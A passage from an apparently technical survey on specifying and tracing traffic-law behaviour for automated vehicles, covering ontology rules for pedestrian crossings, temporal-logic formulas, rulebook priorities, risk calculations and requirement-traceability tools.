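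Salem and colleagues removed the condition on the pedestrian's exact location. A pedestrian's presence is now enough to make the car stop, so it stops in both scenarios. They consider this legally sensible because German courts have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross without using the markings. However, they point out that the car now stops for anyone standing on the sidewalk close to a crossing, including people chatting or waiting for a bus. They propose adding the pedestrian's posture in a later round.

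The repair leaves another problem, which is where the car stops. Rule 4 specifies the maneuver but not its location, and the accompanying description has the car stop at the crossing. In scenario B, the pedestrian steps onto the road at a point the car reaches before the crossing, so a car that stopped at the painted lines would already have driven through the spot where the pedestrian is walking. Developers would therefore have to specify the stopping point relative to the pedestrian, which a description without distances can do only roughly.

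A better repair might start from the general duty to avoid collisions, which would make the car stop for anyone entering its path, with or without a crossing. Section 26 could then cover only people who want to use a crossing. Salem and colleagues' procedure allows this, since developers may go back and add a source. Unlike the repaired rules, which still require a valid crossing, the duty would also protect someone like Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed far from any crosswalk.

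In the 2022 version, the second scenario exposed a different kind of fault. A parked car hid the pedestrian until the approaching car was close to the crossing. The developers had built their ontology around the first scenario, where the view was clear, so it contained no concept of a hidden area and no rule could refer to one. Nobody had recorded the assumption that the car could see everything, so the fault could not be traced to it either. Salem and colleagues conclude that experts still have to review every scenario, since the program detects only logical errors, not missing knowledge.

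### Do the rules tell the car to drive on?

Both languages that Salem and colleagues use follow the open-world assumption, under which a statement missing from the model counts as unknown rather than false. People read a train timetable with the opposite assumption. If it lists no train at three o'clock, they conclude that there is none. Under the open-world assumption, they wouldn't know whether there was one.

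Salem and colleagues argue that this suits the problem, because developers do not know about conditions they haven't considered. But it makes one of their results hard to reproduce. They report that in scenario B the car should continue at its desired speed, but of the four published rules, only rule 4 leads to a maneuver, and that maneuver is stopping. When rule 3 does not apply, neither does rule 4, so the reasoner derives no maneuver. It cannot infer from a lack of evidence that the pedestrian does not intend to cross.

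An unpublished rule may fill this gap, but it would be hard to write. If it allowed the car to continue whenever its mission is to follow the road, it would also apply in scenario A, where stopping is supposed to be the only option. The rule would need the further condition that no pedestrian intends to cross, but SWRL cannot treat a missing fact as false. Developers could enter "no crossing intention" by hand as a separate fact, but they would then have settled the question before the reasoner started.

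The other possibility is that the car drives on by default when no rule applies. Beck and colleagues explicitly adopt this convention in their model, where driving along an open road is an existing state that needs no justification and only a change, such as braking, counts as an action. This is a natural way to describe traffic, but it is a risky default in a safety specification because it permits the car to continue under any conditions its writers forgot.

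Developers could instead treat an empty result as an error. Salem and colleagues mention this in passing as an example of what safety analyses could detect. Under that policy, scenario B would have produced a warning before anyone worked out that the car hits the pedestrian. The same warning would appear on every ordinary street until developers specified when the car may drive on, which would take a lot of work. But a car uses permission to continue more than any other part of its specification, and that permission needs a source and a list of assumptions as much as the duty to stop does.

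### Graphs for lawyers, diagrams for engineers

Few lawyers can read SWRL, and Salem and colleagues found it hard to communicate what their specification contained. They drew causal behavior graphs for discussions with legal experts. Each node in these graphs is a fact, and each arrow shows that one fact leads to another under some rule. The arrows never form a loop. The graph for the crossing runs from the captured signs through the valid crossing and the crossing intention to the stop.

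Salem and colleagues used these graphs to show the lawyers what the engineers had modeled, and the lawyers' comments led to new facts and rules. A graph also helps people spot doubtful steps. A lawyer who sees an arrow from "pedestrian near crossing" to "pedestrian intends to cross" can object to it without knowing anything about ontologies.

For systems engineers, the specification was translated into a sequence diagram in SysML, a graphical language they already use to model technical systems. Each object, such as the pedestrian, the sign or the car, has a vertical line. A fact that connects an object with the car appears as a message between their lines, and a fact that the car infers from other facts appears as a message from the car to itself. The diagram does not show which facts cause which, but engineers can connect it to the parts of the vehicle's architecture that have to carry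 out the behavior.

The lawyers therefore see the reasoning but not the vehicle's behavior, which is all the engineers see. An engineer must consult the ontology or the graph to find out why the car stops, so someone has to keep all three versions consistent. Salem and colleagues found the graphs useful in their own experience, but they did not test whether lawyers find more errors with them.

### The nine requirements

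Before presenting their method, Salem and colleagues derived nine requirements for behavior specifications from earlier research and standards. At the end of the paper, they judge the method against these requirements. The second column paraphrases their verdicts.

| Requirement for the specification | Their verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Derive it explicitly from stakeholder needs | Met | Section 26 and its administrative guideline |
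| 2. Make it adaptable to changing needs and technical limits | Not assessed | Neither changed during the example |
| 3. Keep it consistent in all scenarios considered | Met | A reasoner's check for contradictions |
| 4. Base it on a consistent description of the surroundings | Met | The operational domain ontology |
| 5. Include only scenario details that influence behavior | Met | An argument about how the rules work |
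| 6. Help identify the capabilities the car needs | Not covered | Left to future work |
| 7. Keep it independent of the technical solution | Met | No rule presumes particular functions or components |
| 8. Provide criteria for assessing several maneuvers | Partly met | Only a qualitative comparison with the law |
| 9. Support several levels of detail | Partly met | Only scenarios described in words |

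Five of the nine count as met, but the evidence for them varies in strength. The evidence for the third is the strongest, because a program checked it. The third is also the easiest to meet here, because a handful of rules about one crossing are unlikely to contradict each other.

The verdict on the first requirement is generous, because the rules trace back to only the part of a need that section 26 expresses. The paper opens with the conflicting expectations of passengers and pedestrians at a crossing, but the example never returns to the passengers. In 2022, Salem and colleagues stated that they did not need to rank the rules because their excerpt of the traffic code produced no conflicts. Resolving conflicts is the main difference between norm behavior and target behavior, so the example leaves out the part of the method that developers would probably find hardest.

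For the fifth requirement, Salem and colleagues argue that a rule applies only in scenarios that contain the objects it mentions. This is true, but it concerns when rules apply and doesn't show that the developers left out irrelevant details. They also concede that the reasoner produces redundant conclusions, which someone has to recognize and ignore.

The seventh requirement holds up well. Rule 1 treats any sign in the right zone as captured by the car, so in effect it assumes perfect perception, even though "captured" sounds like a statement about sensors. Salem and colleagues defend this assumption as appropriate at design time, when developers must first decide what the car should do if it knows the situation. Engineers must then deal with imperfect sensors when they build the car.

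The gap in the sixth requirement is surprising, because Beck and colleagues had derived the necessary capabilities from the paths in their graph. The newer method uses the same concepts of facts and rules, so it should allow a similar derivation. At the crossing, the car would need to recognize both signs, locate pedestrians relative to the crossing and, once posture matters, judge how a person is standing.

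The specification lacks the numbers needed for the eighth and ninth requirements. It can classify stopping as compliant, but it cannot compare a gentle stop with a hard one or define how close to the crossing a pedestrian has to be. Developers need these values before they can test a car. Choosing them will involve new assumptions, and Salem and colleagues call this step an open challenge.

### How far the evidence reaches

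Salem and colleagues' main finding is that explicit assumptions helped them identify and repair a fault when the scenario changed slightly. The example shows that the method can work, but the same people designed the method, wrote the rules, picked the scenario that broke them, and judged the repair. Scenario B also differs from scenario A on exactly the point covered by one of the recorded assumptions. A fairer test would use scenarios chosen by someone who had not seen the rules.

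There was also no comparison group. Salem and colleagues contend that the fault would have been harder to find by translating traffic rules directly into logic or by linking requirements to scenarios in a system model, but no one tried to find it using either approach. They reason, plausibly, that nobody can look up an assumption separately if it exists only as part of a formula or a scenario.

The effort this analysis requires is also unknown, since Salem and colleagues, unlike Feng and colleagues, do not report how long their work took. Developers currently enter every object in every scenario by hand, and the reasoner cannot detect mistakes such as a pedestrian placed in the wrong zone. The number of scenarios probably affects the effort more than the number of rules does. The two papers cover three distinct situations at one kind of crossing, and two of the three exposed a fault. This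 rate is weak evidence about other specifications because the researchers chose the situations to illustrate difficulties, but it suggests that rules written for one scenario do not transfer easily to the next.

Salem and colleagues hope to reduce the manual work by generating parts of the ontology from a scenario language that industry tools already support. They also intend to add court decisions and ethical recommendations as sources. Other countries would need their own analysis, because traffic law differs even within the European Union and the four-step opinion is a German convention.

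The method's developers have continued to build on it. In 2025, Nolte and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, cited it as an example of how to represent legal requirements in a structured way. Their case, a pedestrian hidden between parked cars, resembles the one that the 2022 ontology could not express. They identified the missing concept of a hidden area through a hazard analysis in ordinary language. Such an analysis usefully complements the method because it starts from possible harm and can identify objects that no statute mentions.

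Nolte and colleagues did not formalize that case as ontology rules, so it does not test the method on a new problem. For wider use, safety engineers, function developers and machine learning specialists would all have to work with the ontologies, and Nolte and colleagues think these groups will need tools that spare them from learning a new description language.

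## Writing rules in logic and ranking them when they conflict

The rules that Salem and colleagues wrote for a pedestrian crossing contain no distances or times. A program can use them to conclude that a car must stop, but not to check whether a particular car stopped soon enough. To check this, researchers write traffic rules in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what is true always, eventually, or until something else happens. A program can then compare a rule with a recording of a drive and find every moment when the car broke it.

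### From section 4 to a number of meters

Section 4 of the German traffic code requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned this and other motorway rules into formulas. They first collected what the statute, court decisions and legal commentaries require, and restated it in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. They then defined predicates, statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the two vehicles are in the same lane", and combined them into a formula.

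In their restatement of section 4, the car must keep enough distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car has a fixed time to restore it. With the predicates renamed for readability, the formula is:

```
G( same_lane(car, other) ∧ ahead(other, car)
   ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in(other, car) ∧ P(¬cut_in(other, car)) )
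   ⇒ safe_distance(car, other) )
```

G means "at every moment", O means "at some point in the given period up to now", and P means "at the previous moment". The other symbols stand for "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if, then" (⇒). A vehicle that is cutting in now but was not at the previous moment has just begun to cut in. The second line therefore exempts the car from the rule for three seconds after another vehicle starts to cut in.

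The last predicate needs a distance that a computer can calculate:

d = v² / 2b − w² / 2c + v·t

Here v is the car's speed, b is its strongest braking, and t is its reaction time, while w and c are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. As in the earlier calculation for IEEE 2846, the terms are the two vehicles' braking distances and the distance the car covers before it starts to brake.

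Suppose a recording shows both vehicles at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a gap of 15 meters. Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 m/s², c to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. The car then needs 45 meters to stop, the vehicle ahead needs 42.9, and the car covers 9 meters while reacting, so the safe distance is about 11.1 meters. The actual gap is larger, so the car complies at this moment. The program repeats the check for each vehicle ahead and each moment of the recording.

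The result depends heavily on the reaction time. At one second, the safe distance grows to 32.1 meters and the same gap breaks the rule. Germany's schedule of fines is based on half the speedometer reading in meters, which is 54 meters at this speed. Fines start when a driver leaves less than half of that distance, so the police could fine a human driver for a gap that satisfies the formula. An automated car reacts faster, so perhaps it may legally follow more closely, but someone has to argue that, and the only trace of the argument in the formula is the value 0.3. The formula also omits the words "as a rule" and keeps only one exception, for vehicles that cut in, with a three-second limit that is not in section 4.

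Maierhofer and colleagues checked several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% kept a safe distance throughout, 78% obeyed the speed rule, and only 37% obeyed all eight rules tested. Either many people drive illegally, or the formulas are stricter than the law in places, and the recordings alone cannot show which. No vehicle tried to stop, reverse or turn around, so the perfect scores on the rules banning these maneuvers show only that the formulas did not raise false alarms.

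### What a proof can establish

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues had earlier separated two parts of this work in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). They codify a rule by writing its structure in logic while leaving words such as "endangered" undefined, and concretize it by defining those words in terms of positions and speeds.

Section 5 of the German traffic code requires drivers who move left to overtake not to endanger anyone behind. German courts accept that the following driver may have to slow down, as long as this is safe. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore took "not endangered" to mean that the following driver has enough distance to stop in an emergency. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their calculation classifies a gap as safe exactly when the two braking cars would not collide.

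That strong guarantee covers the calculation but not the interpretation of the law. Section 5 also forbids obstructing the vehicle the driver has just overtaken. According to Rizaldi and colleagues' legal analysis, a driver returning to the right lane must not force others to brake, which is a stricter standard than the one for pulling out. Yet the formulas for pulling out and returning use the same safe-distance test. A car could return at a safe distance but more slowly than the overtaken car, make that driver brake, and still satisfy the formula.

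The phrase "as soon as possible" caused more visible trouble. Section 5 requires the overtaking driver to return to the right lane as soon as possible, and the formula required the car to start returning whenever it had enough room, and only then. A simulated car failed because it sometimes had room but was not starting to return. It passed a weaker formula that lets the car start returning only if it has room. But this formula no longer requires the car to return, so a car that stayed in the left lane forever would also pass. Rizaldi and colleagues suggest that a logic with time limits could allow a short delay, though someone would have to choose and justify the limit.

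### How much of a traffic code fits

In *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025), Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues examined how much of a traffic code such formulas can express. Of the 207 sections in the Virginia driving code's chapter on traffic regulation, they set aside 93 that are administrative or do not apply to typical automated vehicles, such as a daily limit on a person's driving hours. Their language, SceneFlow, could express 110 of the remaining 114, or 96%. An earlier language could fully express 87.

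Most of the gain comes from keeping track of individual vehicles. For example, Virginia forbids following another vehicle more closely than is reasonable. Suppose a car is briefly too close to a van, changes lanes, and is then briefly too close to a different vehicle. The car has not followed either one, but a rule written in the earlier language would have reported a violation, because it could state only that the car was too close to something at both moments. In SceneFlow, a variable keeps referring to the same vehicle over time, so the program reports a violation only if the car stays too close to one vehicle.

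The 96% measures what the language can express, not whether anyone has translated 110 provisions correctly. Virginia's rule on following other vehicles requires drivers to consider both vehicles' speed, the traffic and the condition of the road. The formula replaces these considerations with a relation called "too close", which the developers of the software that describes the scene still have to define. A lawyer could therefore approve the formula without knowing which following distances it prohibits.

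Counting every section equally understates the importance of the four provisions that do not fit. They include a ban on reckless driving, which covers any manner of driving that endangers life, limb or property. Lawmakers write such general duties to catch what the specific rules miss. The duty of due care that was missing from Uber's design is also a general duty.

Still, the formulas can be useful before they cover everything. Woodlief and colleagues used them to monitor three research driving systems in 30 simulated test runs and found more than 40 violations, 34 of them failures to yield properly at intersections.

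Later work with the same language had to handle vague timing in a traffic law. Under Virginia law, if two vehicles approach an intersection at approximately the same time, the one on the left yields. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) used a formula that required both vehicles to arrive in the same simulation step, which lasts a twentieth of a second. None of the paper's simulations met that condition. After the researchers replaced "at the next step" with "at some later step", their method produced suitable tests.

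The looser version also fits a vehicle that arrives ten seconds before the other and waits. But at a stop sign, Virginia law requires the vehicle that arrives second to yield, whichever side it is on. The meaning of "approximately" falls somewhere between the two formulas, and neither gives a number of seconds that a lawyer could accept or reject.

### Aircraft requirements and collision rules at sea

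Few engineers write temporal logic comfortably. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write a sentence with fixed fields instead, and generates the formula from it. A requirement for school buses might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | In driverless mode |
| Condition | when a school bus ahead is showing its signals |
| Component | the car |
| Shall | shall |
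| Timing | until the signals are off |
| Response | remain stopped |

The fixed fields make some omissions easy to see. If an engineer leaves the timing field empty, for example, a reviewer can ask how long the car has to stay stopped. But the engineer still has to decide what counts as "ahead", as with the structured English for road rules.

FRET also lets engineers record each requirement's parent and the reason for the requirement. The parent of the sentence above might be "obey the law on school buses". A second requirement under that parent might have the car ask remote assistance if it cannot tell whether the bus's signals are on. These links show where each requirement came from, but not that the requirements together fulfill the parent. If the second requirement let the car act on the answer, one wrong "no" from remote assistance could send the car past the bus, as happened in Austin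 in January 2026.

In 2021, Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff published a temporal-logic version of the 1972 rules for avoiding collisions at sea, covering encounters between two power-driven vessels. Some of these rules are easy to formalize because they contain numbers. For example, a ship is overtaking another if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, the line straight out from its side.

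Other rules don't specify a numerical threshold. Two ships that meet on opposite or "nearly" opposite courses must both turn to starboard, but if their courses cross, only the ship with the other on its starboard side has to keep clear. Suppose two ships' courses are eight degrees away from exactly opposite. Software on the first ship uses a threshold of five degrees, so it classifies this as a crossing and holds its course because the other ship is on its port side. Software on the second ship uses a threshold of ten degrees, so it turns to starboard on the assumption that the first ship will too.

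The collision rules address this problem by requiring a crew in any doubt about whether ships are meeting head-on to assume that they are. But a formula that only compares an angle with a fixed threshold always gives a yes or no, so this safeguard would never apply. Developers would also have to define doubt, perhaps as a band of angles around the threshold, and record why they chose the band's width.

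### The assumptions inside a formula

The examples from Germany and Virginia largely support Salem and colleagues' objection that nobody can look up an assumption separately once it is part of a formula. A reader can see a reaction time of 0.3 seconds but not the argument for it, and learns even less from "too close".

One reply is to annotate the formulas, and Maierhofer and colleagues already list the sections of law beside each one, often with the exact paragraph of a legal commentary, and provide a plain-language version for lawyers. But they list the numbers separately as "user-defined parameters", without sources, including three seconds to recover from a cut-in and 20 km/h as the limit for passing slow traffic at a "slightly higher speed". Changing one of these numbers can change the rule as much as changing the formula, so each needs its own trace link. The link for the reaction time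 could lead to a measurement of how quickly the car brakes and to a lawyer's opinion on whether a car that reacts faster may follow more closely.

A formula can be completely linked to the law and still differ from it in meaning. Westhofen and colleagues, who formalized part of German traffic law, call this the congruence problem in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*. The legal reading of a rule and the system's reading must match in meaning, but they can differ, as in one of Saha and colleagues' rules. Its English description concerns an "uncontrolled" intersection, which normally means one without signs or signals, but its formula requires the car to face a stop sign. Someone who reviewed only the English would approve a different rule from the one the program checks.

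Nobody can prove congruence mathematically, because the law is not written in mathematics, but developers can test for it. They could show lawyers a set of recorded scenes, ask which ones break the rule, and compare their answers with the program's. The most useful scenes would be close to the thresholds, such as a gap of 15 meters at 108 km/h. Disagreements would reveal assumptions that neither side had written down, but agreement on fifty scenes would be little evidence of agreement on a kind of scene that nobody included.

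Exceptions are also difficult to handle in ordinary logic. A new fact never cancels a conclusion, so developers have to build each exception into the rule it limits. *REDriver* (2024), which uses a formal language for the traffic laws of China and Singapore, gives an example from Chinese law. Vehicles must not pass a red light, but those turning right may do so if they do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. An ordinary formula has to combine the ban and the exception in one condition. After a few more exceptions, a reader can no longer tell which part of the condition came from which source.

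Defeasible logic keeps them apart, because a conclusion stands only until a stronger rule defeats it. The German rules for solid center lines could become:

1. If the center line is solid, the car must not cross it.
2. If an obstacle blocks the lane, the car may cross the line to pass it.
3. Rule 2 is stronger than rule 1.

Developers can link the first rule to the traffic sign and the second to the court decisions, whereas Sasdelli and colleagues' normal form merges the two into one condition. If a court narrows the exception, only the second rule has to change. Hanif Bhuiyan, Guido Governatori and colleagues have encoded traffic rules in a version of this logic that also distinguishes obligations from permissions. One of their papers appears in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*.

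A formula with annotations and separate exceptions need not be more opaque than any other specification. The ontology rules for the pedestrian crossing were opaque too, as their extra condition about the blue sign showed. But the annotations have to be kept when the formula is processed further. General formulas become large because they must cover every situation, so Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff, in *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, simplify them for the scenario at hand. The car then plans with a formula that no lawyer has read, and developers need a link from it to the general formula to explain the car's behavior afterwards.

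### Rulebooks

Defeasible logic determines which of two rules applies, but sometimes both apply and the car cannot obey both. Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks for these cases in 2019. A rulebook consists of rules and a priority order among them. Each rule assigns every possible maneuver a violation score, which is zero if the maneuver complies and rises with the severity of the violation.

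To compare two maneuvers, a program looks for rules on which they score differently. Maneuver A is at least as good as maneuver B if, for every rule on which A does worse, A does better on some higher-ranked rule. A car that swerves over a center line to avoid a cyclist breaks a lane rule but does better on the higher-ranked rule against collisions, so swerving is the better maneuver. No saving in time or gain in comfort can make up for a collision. This is the main difference from methods that add up weighted penalties, where a large enough gain in progress could outweigh a safety violation unless someone has chosen the weights carefully.

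The order may be partial, with some pairs of rules left unranked. Two maneuvers can then be incomparable, so the rulebook gives no basis for choosing between them. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe a variant in which every pair of rules is comparable, although rules may share a rank. This makes decisions easier for the car, but it forces developers to rank rules even where they have no good reason for either order. With a partial order, developers can leave those rules unranked, which keeps the missing decision visible.

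### Staying stopped or making way

As a constructed example based on Waymo's school bus conflict, suppose a driverless car has stopped for a school bus whose signals are on. The car calculates that it is blocking the bus, which its developers classified as a priority vehicle. It can either wait 20 seconds for the signals to go off or immediately drive 12 meters past the bus. No child is crossing.

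| Rule | Violation if it waits | Violation if it drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone | 0 | 0 |
| Stay stopped while the bus shows its signals | 0 | 12 meters driven |
| Do not block a priority vehicle | 20 seconds | 0 |

The rule against hitting anyone ranks first, but both maneuvers satisfy it, so it doesn't decide between them. Waiting is better if staying stopped ranks second, and driving on is better if making way does. If the two rules have no order, the maneuvers are incomparable. Even the language before SceneFlow could express Virginia's section on passing stopped school buses (46.2-859), so formalizing the duty to stop is not the obstacle.

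The size of the violations does not affect the result. Under the first order, the car would wait even if it blocked the other vehicle for ten minutes. Under the second, it would drive past the bus to save one second. The developers therefore make the important decision when they rank the rules, and a reviewer who checks only the two rules would find a sensible source for each and miss that decision.

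If making way for buses began as a courtesy, the source of the ranking is fairly clear, since the Texas statute on school buses should normally outrank a courtesy. A trace link for the ranking could record that reasoning, along with the assumption that the blocked vehicle has no legal right of way over the stopped car.

That assumption fails if the blocked vehicle is an ambulance with its siren on, because Texas law also requires drivers to make way for emergency vehicles, so both rules rest on statutes. The developers would need a court decision, advice from the authorities or an explicit judgment of their own, perhaps that the car should stay where it is unless it can make way without passing the bus. They would also have to split the category "priority vehicle", because buses and ambulances need different places in the ranking.

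### ScenicRules

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests driving software against a rulebook. They collected 19 rules from earlier research, covering collisions, distances to other road users, time left before a possible collision, lanes, speed, progress and comfort. Because 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, they divided the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. Rules against colliding and leaving the drivable area come first, and progress and passenger comfort come last.

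They present this order only as a starting point. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress might rank above staying on the correct side of the road. To test their order, they used an existing dataset called Reasonable Crowd, in which people chose between two possible drives at a time across 92 scenarios. They left out progress and comfort because the data did not support them.

The rulebook matched the majority's choice in about 81% of pairs. A statistical model trained on such choices reached 82%, but the reasons for its output are harder to inspect. The typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, which left little room for improvement. When Chang and colleagues adjusted the order of the groups for each scenario, the rulebook's score rose to 86%. They apparently fitted these orders to the same choices they used for scoring, so some gain was to be expected.

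In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default order favors changing lanes to keep more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had come close to the car themselves. The adjusted order therefore ranks predictable behavior above extra distance. A developer could cite this preference as a source, just as it could cite custom. But such preferences can conflict with the law, since a majority might well prefer Tesla's rolling stops too.

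The most interesting result for tracing comes from a variant of the rules in which Chang and colleagues changed how the program decides which vehicles are in front of the car and which are beside it. The preferred drive changed in only 23 pairs, and agreement with people stayed almost the same, but a different rule decided the comparison in 251 cases. Testing only the car's behavior would barely reveal such a change, although the recorded reason for that behavior might now be wrong.

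The driving tests used 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports, with 30 variations of each scenario in details such as speed and braking. The systems tested were a simple rule-based planner and a learned driving policy. Between 77% and 99% of the runs broke at least one rule, depending on the software and the type of scenario. These figures are less alarming than they sound because the rules include lane centering and comfort, and neither system represents the best current driving software.

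The benchmark also gives each run an overall error value that counts breaking one rule as worse than breaking all the rules ranked below it. This value ignores how badly the car broke each rule, so brushing another car counts the same as hitting it at full speed. If the two school bus rules had no order, waiting and driving on would also receive the same error value, and this apparent tie would hide the fact that nobody had decided which rule comes first.

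Chang and colleagues took their 19 rules from research papers rather than statutes, and none of the rules covers traffic lights, stop signs or school buses. To reproduce Waymo's conflict, a developer would have to add both school bus rules and then find a source for their ranking.

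## Keeping the links through design, learned components and tests

A ranked set of rules determines which maneuver a car should perform, such as keeping its lane and stopping before a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. Engineers then work out what the car must recognize, predict and control to perform the maneuver, assign each task to a component, and write code or train a model for it. Each step adds decisions that no law or stakeholder made, so each step needs its own links.

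### From a stop to a time budget

Developers can specify capabilities, also called behavioral competencies, as a level between the maneuver and the components. Nolte and colleagues describe a capability as combining something the car must be able to do, the behavior that results, and how well the car must perform. The capability explains why the car can carry out the maneuver, and engineers can base pass criteria on its performance level.

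Suppose a driverless van approaches the crossing at 50 km/h and should brake at no more than 3 m/s² for the comfort of its passengers. It needs about 32 meters to stop, plus 7 meters if half a second passes between the pedestrian coming into view and the brakes taking hold. If the van must recognize the pedestrian 40 meters before its stopping point, engineers might divide the work like this, with values invented for illustration:

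| Capability | Component requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the crossing | Camera software reports the painted lines from 40 meters | Approaches at night, in rain and with worn paint |
| Recognize a pedestrian | Detector reports the person within 0.2 seconds | Recorded scenes, including people in wheelchairs |
| Predict whether the person will cross | Prediction software answers within 0.1 seconds, and answers yes if unsure | Recordings of people crossing, chatting or waiting for a bus |
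| Plan the stop | Planner sends the braking command within 0.1 seconds | Simulated approaches |
| Brake in time | Brakes take hold within 0.1 seconds and reach 3 m/s² | Track tests on wet and dry roads |

Because the four times add up to the half second, their links are easy to lose. If the detector team switches to a more accurate model that takes 0.4 seconds, the team may update its own requirement and pass its test, but the van would then stop about two meters too late. To prevent this, the detector's time limit needs a link to the whole calculation, including the assumed speed and braking.

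Links also get lost between tools. Arief and colleagues observe that companies keep high-level requirements in a tender document or ticket system and tests in the code repository, and that people reconstruct the connection by hand, if at all.

The car industry's standards only partly prevent this. ISO 26262 requires links for safety requirements. However, Nolte and Maurer (2025), in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, find that ISO 21448 calls traceability "desirable" without specific demands, so companies have much freedom in what they record. By contrast, the general systems engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, requires traceability documentation for every process it defines.

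Nolte and Maurer also show how to keep a link in the design. They model a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars in SysML and link the pedestrian to a stakeholder group, the general public. An engineer who wanted to simplify the model by removing the pedestrian would see whose interests were at stake. However, such models cannot guarantee completeness, and Nolte and Maurer concede that drawing them by hand is tedious, especially for people without systems engineering experience.

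### Insufficiencies, measures and risk

Under ISO 26262, developers write safety concepts that specify measures against malfunctions. ISO 21448 doesn't explain how to write an equivalent for intended behavior that is itself unsafe. *Toward a Model-Based Approach for Behavioral Safety Concepts in Automated Driving*, from the Technical University of Braunschweig, proposes a behavioral safety concept in the form of a SysML model that links insufficiencies in the target behavior to the safety measures that address them.

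At the crossing, one insufficiency is that the car infers a pedestrian's intention only from where the person is standing. The measure might be to consider posture and movement too. If someone later wants to remove that measure to save computing time, the link shows which danger would return. The evidence for the proposal is an example model for one scenario and a check against the objectives of ISO 21448.

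Such a link does not show whether the measure is sufficient. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the risk of the specified behavior with an explicit limit. Developers look for hazards in the target behavior and estimate the probability and severity of harm. If the risk exceeds the limit, they write a safety goal, add measures and estimate the risk again.

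They first assume that the car does exactly what they specified, so any danger they find comes from the specification. Once that risk is acceptable, they add the risk of deviations, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. The sum has to stay below the accepted risk:

r(target behavior) + r(deviations) < r(accepted)

The example is the pedestrian who steps into the road between the car and the crossing, a case that exposed a fault in the rules for section 26. Salem and colleagues imagine 1,000 driverless vans in Berlin, each operating 22 hours a day, for a total of about 8 million hours a year. They assume three near misses per van per year at crossings and one death for every 3,000 near misses. That makes one death a year, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

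Berlin's crossings had one recorded pedestrian death in six years, with about 359 million driving hours a year, which gives a rate of 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour for human drivers. The fleet's risk is about 270 times as high, so the developers have to change the specified behavior.

The paper gives Berlin's annual mileage as 8.623 million kilometers, but its result requires 8.623 billion. With the printed figure, human drivers would be almost four times as dangerous as the fleet, and the same faulty rules would pass. Readers can find this error only because the paper shows every step, which is why such calculations belong in the record.

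Salem and colleagues make clear that the numbers are illustrative, and the human rate rests on a single death. A bigger weakness for tracing is that the derived requirement omits the result. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users at crossings, and the requirement derived from it is to detect crossing intentions "reliably". If the factor of 270 were right, the new behavior would have to prevent more than 99.6% of the deaths, but a test engineer could not recover that figure from the word "reliably". The framework calls for recording the necessary risk reduction and how dependable the measure has to be with each such requirement, but the example leaves both out.

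### Links that a build can check

Developers can also put links to requirements in the program itself. *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) describes a tool that generates a small piece of code, called a Traceable, for each requirement in a company's database. Programmers refer to the Traceable in the functions that implement the requirement and in the tests that check it. If someone withdraws the requirement, programmers first get a warning wherever the code refers to its Traceable. After a grace period, the Traceable disappears, and the program does not compile until they have dealt with every reference.

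The build therefore fails when a link points to a requirement that no longer exists, but not when a programmer never made the link. If someone wrote the stopping function without mentioning its requirement, the program would still compile, and the missing link would appear only in a report on which requirements have references. The program would also compile if the requirement's wording changed from "pedestrian" to "pedestrian or wheelchair user", because the identifier would stay the same. The tool can, however, flag that the requirement is newer than the code.

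A reference also doesn't prove that the code meets the requirement. Schlathölter acknowledges this and suggests using language models to flag doubtful references for human review. Schlathölter evaluates the tool, Ariadne, only by using it to trace its own requirements, and reports no measurements of the errors it prevented or the time it took. Ariadne generates Java, C and C++, but engineers write much of machine learning code in Python, which has no compiler to reject a reference to a missing element.

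VNVSPEC, Arief and colleagues' framework for machine-readable specifications, connects requirements to test results. Its developers applied it to its own 36 requirements, all of which now have passing evidence. However, the project's history shows no change that these checks blocked, so it is unclear whether they catch real defects. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since with 10,000 synthetic requirements most operations took less than 0.4 seconds and loading the file took about ten seconds.

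Arief and colleagues also planted four kinds of wording defect in each of the 36 requirements:

| Planted defect | Detected |
|---|---|
| Escape clause ("where possible and as appropriate") | 36 of 36 |
| Missing acceptance criteria | 36 of 36 |
| Vague terms ("fast and user-friendly") | 17 of 36 |
| A second condition in the same requirement | 0 of 36 |

The checker found even the 17 vague terms by luck, because it flagged the word "and". It probably would not have flagged a requirement to detect crossing intentions "reliably" unless that word was on its list.

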